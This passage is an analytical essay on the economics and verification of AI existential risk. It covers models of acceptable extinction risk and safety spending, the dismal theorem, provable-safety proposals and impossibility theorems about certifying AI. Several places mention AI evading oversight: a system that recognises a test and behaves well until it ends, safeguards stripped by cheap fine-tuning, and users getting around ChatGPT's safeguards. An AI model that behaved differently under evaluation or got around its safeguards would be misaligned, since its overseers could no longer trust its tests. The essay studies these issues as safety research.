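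With **logarithmic utility** (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the planner should accept the 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, chance of human extinction over that period.

With stronger curvature (γ = 2), a year's utility is 7 − 1/c and v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, she stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2 percent.

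The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, whereas logarithmic utility has none. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, which is too little to justify a large risk of extinction.

If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should never start the AI, whichever curvature she uses, because g ÷ δ is then 5 and v is already 6. She should start it only if δ is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. This limit depends on income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is about 0.8 percent.

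### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption, and lets AI reduce deaths from other causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept for four kinds of success. The second column gives the value of the future in units of utility, calculated from his formula with γ = 2.

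| Outcome | Value of the future, γ = 2 | Acceptable risk, γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – | – | – |
| 10 percent growth | 342 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth, half the death rate | 458 | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 467 | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The planner discounts future years at 2 percent a year, 1 percent for impatience (net of births) and 1 percent for deaths. A constant utility of 7, the ceiling, is therefore worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent and the value rises to 467. Longer lives add years, and the ceiling applies only to the value of each year. Even without extra growth, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent.

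Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate almost as far as the model allows, with infinite consumption and γ at 2. If the death rate stays the same, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too. The 91 percent figure is partly due to the model's fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. In a simpler example with the same number of births every year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

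Like Bostrom's model, these calculations treat an x% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of x% of the population, as Jones acknowledges. They also leave out the options of waiting and of paying for safety research.

The acceptable risk also depends heavily on what would happen without AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate anyway, that reduction is not a benefit of AI. Assuming the lower death rate both with and without AI cuts the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth from 29 to about 4 percent. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI saving lives that nothing else would save.

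### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build the AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which describes how people trade money against small risks. Government agencies use it to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

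American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, paying that amount in yearly instalments would take 5 to 10 percent of income.

That is what people should be willing to pay to remove the risk entirely. What they should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Let s be the share of GDP spent on safety, δ the extinction risk, and V the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. At the best level of spending,

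s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so s is about 1.8 percent. Jones considers this figure cautious.

His fuller model makes η depend on how much people have already spent. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

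When he changes one assumption at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9 percent, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. Halving the risk to 0.5 percent gives 8.3 percent. The best share falls to 7.2 percent if a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50. It also falls, to 12.5 percent, if a year's GDP would remove 80 percent, because a smaller sum is then enough to remove most of that risk.

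Jones then ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in 33 percent it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the proportion of runs at zero fell to 13 percent. Apart from the variants with altruism, none of these results count future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

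Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that such sums are realistic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Using an earlier model and an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, he and two colleagues had calculated that it would be worth paying 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

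Covid-19 shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of this size, but it is less useful for predicting what AI safety spending would achieve. Staying at home clearly reduced contact with infected people, whereas nobody knows how far a given sum spent on alignment research would lower the chance of extinction.

### When the expected loss is infinite

Jones's simulations still assign a probability to every level of risk. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined cases where people have to infer the odds of a disaster from limited evidence. He concluded, in what he called the "dismal theorem", that the calculation can then fail to give a usable answer.

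In his model, people know the average growth of consumption over the next two centuries or so but not how widely growth might vary around that average. If they knew the spread and the outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme collapses would be so improbable that they would add little to the expected loss. But they have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and it could be much larger than those observations suggest. Allowing for this possibility gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls relatively slowly as the disaster gets bigger.

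As disasters get larger, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises very fast. If a disaster's size is the fall in the logarithm of consumption, and its probability falls with the tenth power of its size, then going from size 5 to size 10 divides the probability by about 1,000. With γ at 2, it also multiplies the value of an extra unit by about 22,000. Going from 10 to 20 divides the probability by about 1,000 again but multiplies that value by almost 500 million. Summed over ever larger disasters, the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. A society that took this literally would sacrifice almost everything today to secure that unit. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of evidence makes this expected value finite.

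Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk, and in both cases the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. That last assumption leads to the absurd conclusion that society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

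He also looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but the tail was too thin to trigger the theorem unless γ was about 4 or more, which is higher than most estimates. This is weak evidence about AI, since every country in the data survived. His more useful point here is that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes make no difference to the choice between policies, however large the expected loss.

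The usual fix is to limit how bad the worst outcome can be. Weitzman himself did this by setting a floor under consumption, derived from something like the value of a statistical life. The floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if avoiding catastrophe is worth 100 years of consumption per person, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 years. The expected loss is then finite but depends heavily on the floor, and nobody knows its correct value. In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's particular form.

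Jones's spending model has a limit of this kind. It treats extinction as a loss of about 180 years of consumption for each person alive today, so a 1 percent risk can't count for more than 1.8 years. This avoids the infinite sum, but the limit comes from a moral choice about whose lives to count. Including one future generation triples the loss. For someone with an impersonal view who expects trillions of future people, the loss is still finite but so large that reducing even a tiny risk could outweigh every other use of money.

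### Which of Jones's results survive unknown odds

With γ at 2 and v starting at 6, the planner in the first model should never accept a total extinction risk above about 5.4 percent for the sake of higher consumption. This limit follows from Jones's stopping rule and holds for every yearly risk and growth rate. She stops early or never starts if the yearly risk is high, and stops once further wealth adds too little if it is low. People can therefore agree that growth alone does not justify a large extinction risk, however much they disagree about the yearly risk. With logarithmic utility they can't, because the acceptable total ranges from zero to about 63 percent, depending on the yearly risk.

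The conclusion about whether to start the AI at all is more fragile, because it changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, and no one can currently distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

In the second model, a planner may need only a range of probabilities to decide. With γ at 2, a planner who knows only that the one-time risk is between 5 and 25 percent should reject an AI that offers 10 percent growth and accept one that also halves the death rate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was within this range, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. For people who share that estimate, whether AI would improve medicine enough to halve the death rate matters more to the decision than the exact probability of extinction.

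The spending results are less stable. The table applies the 2025 paper's formula to a wider range of risks and levels of effectiveness than the paper's reported simulations, with everything else at the baseline. Each entry is the best level of yearly spending as a percentage of GDP.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
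| 50% | 0 | 15.8 | 40 |
| 20% | 0 | 7.2 | 52 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 38 |

At baseline effectiveness, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile if the extinction risk is above about 0.26 percent. Most people who take the danger seriously would put the risk higher than that, so they can agree to spend a substantial amount without agreeing on the odds. They would need to agree on the odds to set the exact share, which rises from 1 to 40 percent of GDP as the risk rises from 0.26 to 10 percent.

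The advice also fails if spending does little to reduce the risk. If a year's GDP would remove only 5 percent of the removable risk, spending nothing is best unless the total risk exceeds about 3 percent. Gan mentions Amodei's view that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but treats this as a reason for optimism, not as a figure to use in planning.

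One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, much more than today's budgets. Even if researchers could measure what current spending achieves, they would learn little from it about the effect of the last $100 billion. A government could reasonably start well below Jones's shares of GDP and increase spending as it learned what the money achieved.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

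If v rises with income, people should become more cautious as they get richer. With γ at 2, doubling an American's consumption raises the value of a year of life from about $240,000 to about $1 million, so the value of life grows much faster than income. Further consumption adds less and less to wellbeing, while extra years of life keep their value. Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this idea in 2007 to explain why health spending takes up a growing share of income.

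Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to human survival in a 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to pay for sufficient protection. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the odds of surviving in the long run. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

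In that draft, the danger came from total consumption. Thorstad objected that it comes from technology, and a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models it that way. Better technology raises both the hazard rate and the amount people could consume, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first she gives up nothing and the hazard rate climbs. Later, when people are richer and the future is worth more to them, she gives up a growing share and the hazard rate falls. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough to leave humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely, but if γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

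In their example, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology skips ten years of risk, which raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

This is a serious challenge to Jones's first paper, in which a society that switches off the AI faces no extinction risk. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already threaten humanity, stagnation is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a further version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

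But their argument supports speeding up technology in general, and AI could advance much faster than the defences against it. They also assume that danger comes mainly from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, as with a first attempt at superintelligence, developing it sooner may not reduce the risk.

The assumption of a planner is another weak point. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Wealth makes safety more affordable, but a government that expects to lose a war if it slows down may still not spend money on it.

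The argument is also weaker if the main danger from AI comes within ten years, because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year will have made people only about 22 percent richer by then. With γ at 2, this raises v from 6 to about 7.5, so they would pay only modestly more for safety. Growth fast enough to make them much richer in that time would probably have to come from AI itself.

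## Whether to demand a proof of safety before building

Bostrom and Jones ask how large a risk of extinction is worth taking. Some researchers would rather not take one, and want nobody to build superintelligence until its developers can show that it is safe. The strictest version of this demand requires a safety certificate, which is a proof, rather than test results, that a system meets a stated safety property. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that such proofs are the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do.

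Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how developers might meet the demand for a proof of safety. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. Tests are not enough, because they can reveal failures but cannot rule out others. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

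### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs three things besides the AI. The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. The **verifier** checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, its specification excludes sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier has to show that the risk from each order is below a set limit.

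A proof of safety need only show that the probability of harm stays below a figure that society would choose. The comparison is with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Testing can also put a bound on the failure rate, but a weak one. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a clean record 37 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three in a million. Showing at the same confidence that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion miles without a failure. The bound also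 holds only while the roads resemble those in the test, and an AI that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

World models will be partly wrong too, so the guarantee has to allow for this. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it meets it in the real world with a probability of at least

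(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90 percent for 100 steps, 37 percent for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. A useful guarantee for a system that runs for years therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or frequent new proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system that can take over safely.

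### Why no program can check every program

Several authors have argued that certificates of this kind are impossible. Their arguments go back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Never produces a harmful output" is one of these properties, if harm can be defined precisely.

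*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to a control system that would block a program if it was going to harm people and let it run otherwise. Such a system needs a harm checker that works on any program. If one existed, it could determine whether any program T stops. A new program could first run T in isolation and then run a routine that harms people, so it would do harm exactly when T stops. Checking the new program for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

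To connect this with superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They acknowledge that engineers have verified limited programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think these methods are useless for a machine meant to solve problems like epidemics and poverty. They also concede that approximate methods exist for other problems that no algorithm can solve exactly. At best, people would have to accept a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

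### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different kind of limit: under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

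The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Assume that A itself always stops and gives the same answer each time. Write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A's answer is "always stops", G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A answered "always stops", it would be wrong, so a safe A never gives that answer. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI under the definition. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result for systems that answer at random, for planning and for finding routes through a network. They have a similar result for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

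The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its definitions. A system could outperform every human scientist and still not count as an AGI because it declined to answer one puzzle about itself. "Safe" means truthful, so a system could count as safe while helping someone build a weapon. The human's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because it comes from trusting A. A second AI that made the same assumption about A could prove just as easily that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may rely on looser definitions, to which their result does not apply.

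### Two classifiers and three requirements

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a simple example to show how difficult it is to certify a system from its answers. A classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so its threshold must be no higher than 0.05. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 outputs 1 on 96 percent of the range and is aligned, while one with a threshold of 0.06 outputs 1 on only 94 percent and is misaligned.

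The two classifiers differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Both output 0 at 0.03 and 1 at 0.5. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both classifiers output 1 every time. She then has the same evidence about both and must give them the same verdict, so she either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

More tests narrow the gap but don't close it. The n test points divide the range of possible thresholds into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which covers 1 ÷ (n + 1) of the range or more. If the dividing line between aligned and misaligned falls in the middle of that interval, a tester who never approves a misaligned classifier must reject every aligned classifier with a threshold in the lower half. That half covers at least 0.05 of the range with 9 tests and at least 0.0005 with 999.

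However, the example is easier than Agarwal suggests. A tester who knows the standard can run the classifier on 0.05. An output of 1 proves that the threshold is below 0.05, and an output of 0 proves that it is 0.05 or higher, so her only possible mistake is to reject a classifier whose threshold is exactly 0.05. If she can read the threshold in the code, she doesn't need to run any tests.

Neither shortcut works for a large neural network. Nobody knows which inputs are the revealing ones, and the network's rule is spread over billions of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A computer can read those numbers, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no method can do it quickly in every case. For AI systems that can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory,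 Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking their behavior, however long it runs.

Agarwal combines these barriers into a trilemma. A verifier is **sound** if it never certifies a misaligned system, **complete** if it never rejects an aligned one, and **tractable** if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. No verifier can be all three for every system over an unlimited range of inputs, but a verifier can have any two of these properties.

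| Requirements met | Procedure for the classifiers | Procedure for neural networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Test every fraction between 0 and 1 | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, for networks and inputs of limited size | Endless for the classifiers; exponential time in the worst case for networks |
| Sound and tractable | Certify behaviour on part of the range only | Bound propagation, which calculates guaranteed limits on the output across a region of inputs | No certificate outside the region |
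| Complete and tractable | Call every classifier aligned | Approve every system that scores above a set level on a substitute measure, such as a model of human ratings | Misaligned systems can pass, even a classifier with a threshold of 0.99 |

Most safety evaluations of today's AI models belong in the last row. They are quick and apply to any model, but a good score proves nothing about untested inputs.

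Agarwal also claims that the two barriers are independent, so a breakthrough in computing would not remove the testing barrier. This is true only of verifiers that learn about a system by giving it inputs. A verifier that reads the network's weights faces only the computational barrier, which concerns the worst case. Exact solvers can already handle moderately sized components, such as a machine's controller.

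In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Bound propagation certified areas covering up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive for areas covering 64 percent or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was above 0.0002. Agarwal takes this to confirm the trilemma, but the network was right at only 95 percent of the points in a test grid. Its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case it was correct not to certify the whole region.

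### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a system is safe today may be worth little if the system can change its own code tomorrow. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour. Suppose that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule, while at least one safe program becomes unsafe. Then keeping the same safety status after the change is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem therefore applies again, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property.

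Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an automatic certificate can remain valid only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. On this view, appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough to audit an AGI would also be an AGI and would need certifying too.

The paper's conclusion is stronger than its theorem. In its own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule for producing a successor keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and deletes the rest. No successor is safe under this rule, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict with certainty that the next one will not be. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

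Other rules do make the future undecidable. Suppose each successor first searches for an input to which the original program answers 1, and starts working normally only when it finds one. It will answer every input if the original ever answers 1, but no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, whether that happens. So the danger depends on which changes a system may make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers could avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

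### Particular systems and finite machines

All these theorems are about methods that must work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that engineers don't need such a method. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, developers need a proof only for the system they intend to run, and they can design that system to make the proof easier. They could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, so the assumption Alfonseca and colleagues rely on would not hold. CSER adds that a system could be predictable in principle and still be far too complicated to predict in practice.

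*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build a system that provably has a desired property. One is to start from components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The other is to have a "judge" program check each of the AI's outputs and replace any it rejects with a harmless answer that it accepts. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the AI inside is like.

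The filter works only if the AI finishes its calculation and produces an output to judge. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an AI agent that calls the network repeatedly may not, so Melo and colleagues would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. Writing a judge that recognises every harmful output is harder, and they do not claim to have done it. If the judge approves a dangerous plan because it looks harmless, the system is still dangerous even though the proof is valid.

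They also point out that real computers are finite. A network whose input is L bits long has 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check each one. But 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text, already give around 10^301 possibilities. Checking them all would take hopelessly long unless the system has a structure that lets the verifier check many inputs together.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite machine is not enough, because a self-modifying AI could turn into many others. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can settle every safety question across all finite machines. This is correct, but it is another result about all cases, and developers who fixed the hardware and restricted the modifications would have to check only the machines they had allowed.

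The mathematics therefore does not rule out a provably safe superintelligence, but neither CSER nor Melo and colleagues show that anyone can build one. A developer could refute the pessimists by producing a certificate for one capable system, but the successful examples so far are for much smaller systems.

### Proofs about a poorly modelled world

A more practical objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, and our models of the physical world are rough. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, on the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This could rule out certain kinds of bugs in the program, but it could not guarantee a successful landing, because a short circuit or a faulty transistor might still have ruined the mission.

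For the threats that worry people most, a very large part of the model needed for a proof is missing. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, we would need an accurate model of what it does in a human body, perhaps over years. A proof that a chatbot's answer can't mislead anyone would require a model of its readers and anyone they pass it on to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

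Harm is also hard to define precisely. Developers can use a measurable proxy instead, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a powerful AI optimises for it, an example of Goodhart's law. Better automated theorem provers would help much more with the verifier than with this problem or the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two main replies. The first is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets regulators and critics examine them. This is an advantage over a test report, even if the resulting guarantee is modest.

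Their second reply is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier has to cover every plan that might do harm. Developers would also need a model that people could check, and they would need it before they built the dangerous AI, so a superintelligence's ability to predict the world would not be enough.

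Narrower guarantees look much more achievable. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will refuse every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens does not require a model of the human body, though the list would not stop a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations or shut down after a set time. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the actual machine matched the one in the proof and that nobody had tampered with it.

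### Safe from the AI, but not from its owners

Suppose a company overcame all of this and proved that its superintelligence would do what its owners wanted. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that humanity could still be in serious danger. He thinks the basic problem is the power that such a system provides, whether people or machines use it. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases could also design a terrible virus.

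A careful company could make its system refuse dangerous requests, and might even prove that it always would, but armed forces, open-source developers and people who dislike restrictions could build systems that didn't. Safeguards may also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

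How bad this would be depends partly on whether a cheap and easy technology that could kill most or all of humanity is possible, and nobody knows whether it is. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the vulnerable world hypothesis. If there is one, superintelligence could help people find it much sooner.

Nielsen also argues that alignment work can add to the danger. Researchers developed a technique for training models on human ratings, partly to make AI safer. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous sums into the race to build more powerful systems.

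Nielsen takes most seriously the objection that societies usually manage new dangers as they appear. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for DNA and monitor dangerous groups, and defenders would have superintelligence too. He expects this to work well at first, but doubts that institutions could keep up if capabilities rose suddenly. Some readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He answered that controlling AI may help but is not the same as making it safe, and that working on control alone is not enough. He says he does not know the full solution, but favours work that strengthens governance and defences outside the AI companies.

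Nielsen's broader pessimism depends on a guess that attackers would beat defenders, but his argument about certificates requires much weaker assumptions. A certificate covers one system and one specification, and whoever controls the system chooses the specification. Even a perfect proof that an AI obeys its owner is not reassuring if the owner can't be trusted. A legal requirement for certificates would have to apply to everyone who could build such a system, so people who want one often also propose an international treaty.

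### From "no guarantee" to a decision

Some people argue that nobody should build superintelligence because no complete guarantee of safety is available. Others agree that there is no such guarantee, but reply that we fly in aircraft and take medicines without a mathematical proof that they are harmless, and that we should judge AI by the same standards.

The impossibility theorems alone do not show that superintelligence shouldn't be built. Rice's theorem applies to word processors and banking software as much as to superintelligence, so if the lack of a universal checker were a reason not to build, it would rule out most software. Opponents of building also have to argue that superintelligence, unlike most software, could cause an existential catastrophe if it failed, and that the probability of such a catastrophe is too high without a proof of safety.

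Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, supplies part of this argument with a tool from safety engineering. An F-N curve sets the highest acceptable frequency, F, of accidents that kill N people. A common form is

F × N^α ≤ k,

where k is a constant and α is at least 1. Deadlier accidents must be rarer. Suppose that α is 1 and society tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once a century. It should then tolerate one that kills eight billion people only once in eight billion years. No realistic programme of testing could show that an AI was that safe.

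For Yao, this leaves a choice between limiting AI to what people can verify, accepting a risk they cannot verify, and finding new kinds of methods. But the acceptable frequency in the example is tiny rather than zero, so the rule requires an upper limit on the risk, not certainty. The rule also leaves out the technology's benefits. Bostrom's model includes them and therefore permits far greater risks.

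Opponents of building superintelligence also need a claim about what would happen without it, and nobody can prove that the world would be safe or that every country would obey a ban. Demanding proof only from the builders is one-sided, but there is a decent reason for it, since people can end a delay but can't undo an extinction. However, this reasoning is close to maximin, and like maximin it ignores how probable the worst outcome is.

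The theorems alone don't establish the second conclusion either. Ordinary standards work because most failures are limited and leave survivors who can study them. Engineers learned to build safer bridges partly by studying ones that collapsed. Aircraft tests are informative because an aircraft doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. Anyone who wants to apply ordinary standards to superintelligence has to argue that its early failures will be small enough to learn from, and that its behaviour in tests will predict its behaviour in use.

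The comparison may also imply a stricter standard than its supporters intend. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices already must pass exceptionally strict certification. Regulators ask manufacturers for a detailed argument that the risk is below a stated level, and can challenge each assumption. If the same standard applied to superintelligence, a lack of proof that a system was dangerous would not be enough for developers to release it.

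A regulator could reasonably require proofs for the parts of a system that engineers know how to model, such as access controls and the shutdown mechanism, along with a well-supported limit on the remaining risk. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a mixture of low-effort tests and more ambitious proofs, since nobody knows when the dangerous capabilities will arrive.

How much evidence of safety a decision-maker should demand depends on the risk she would accept. If she would launch at the 19 percent risk in Bostrom's central example, she needs good evidence that the risk is no higher than that, but not a proof. A decision-maker who gives full weight to all future generations may set a limit so low that only a proof could show the risk is below it. She would then have to wait for a proof that may never come.

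## Whether to halt or delay development

A government that won't accept today's risk and can't get a proof of safety can still stop or slow AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence worldwide. The AI company Anthropic took a much smaller step, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

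### The proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out their remedy, which follows the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

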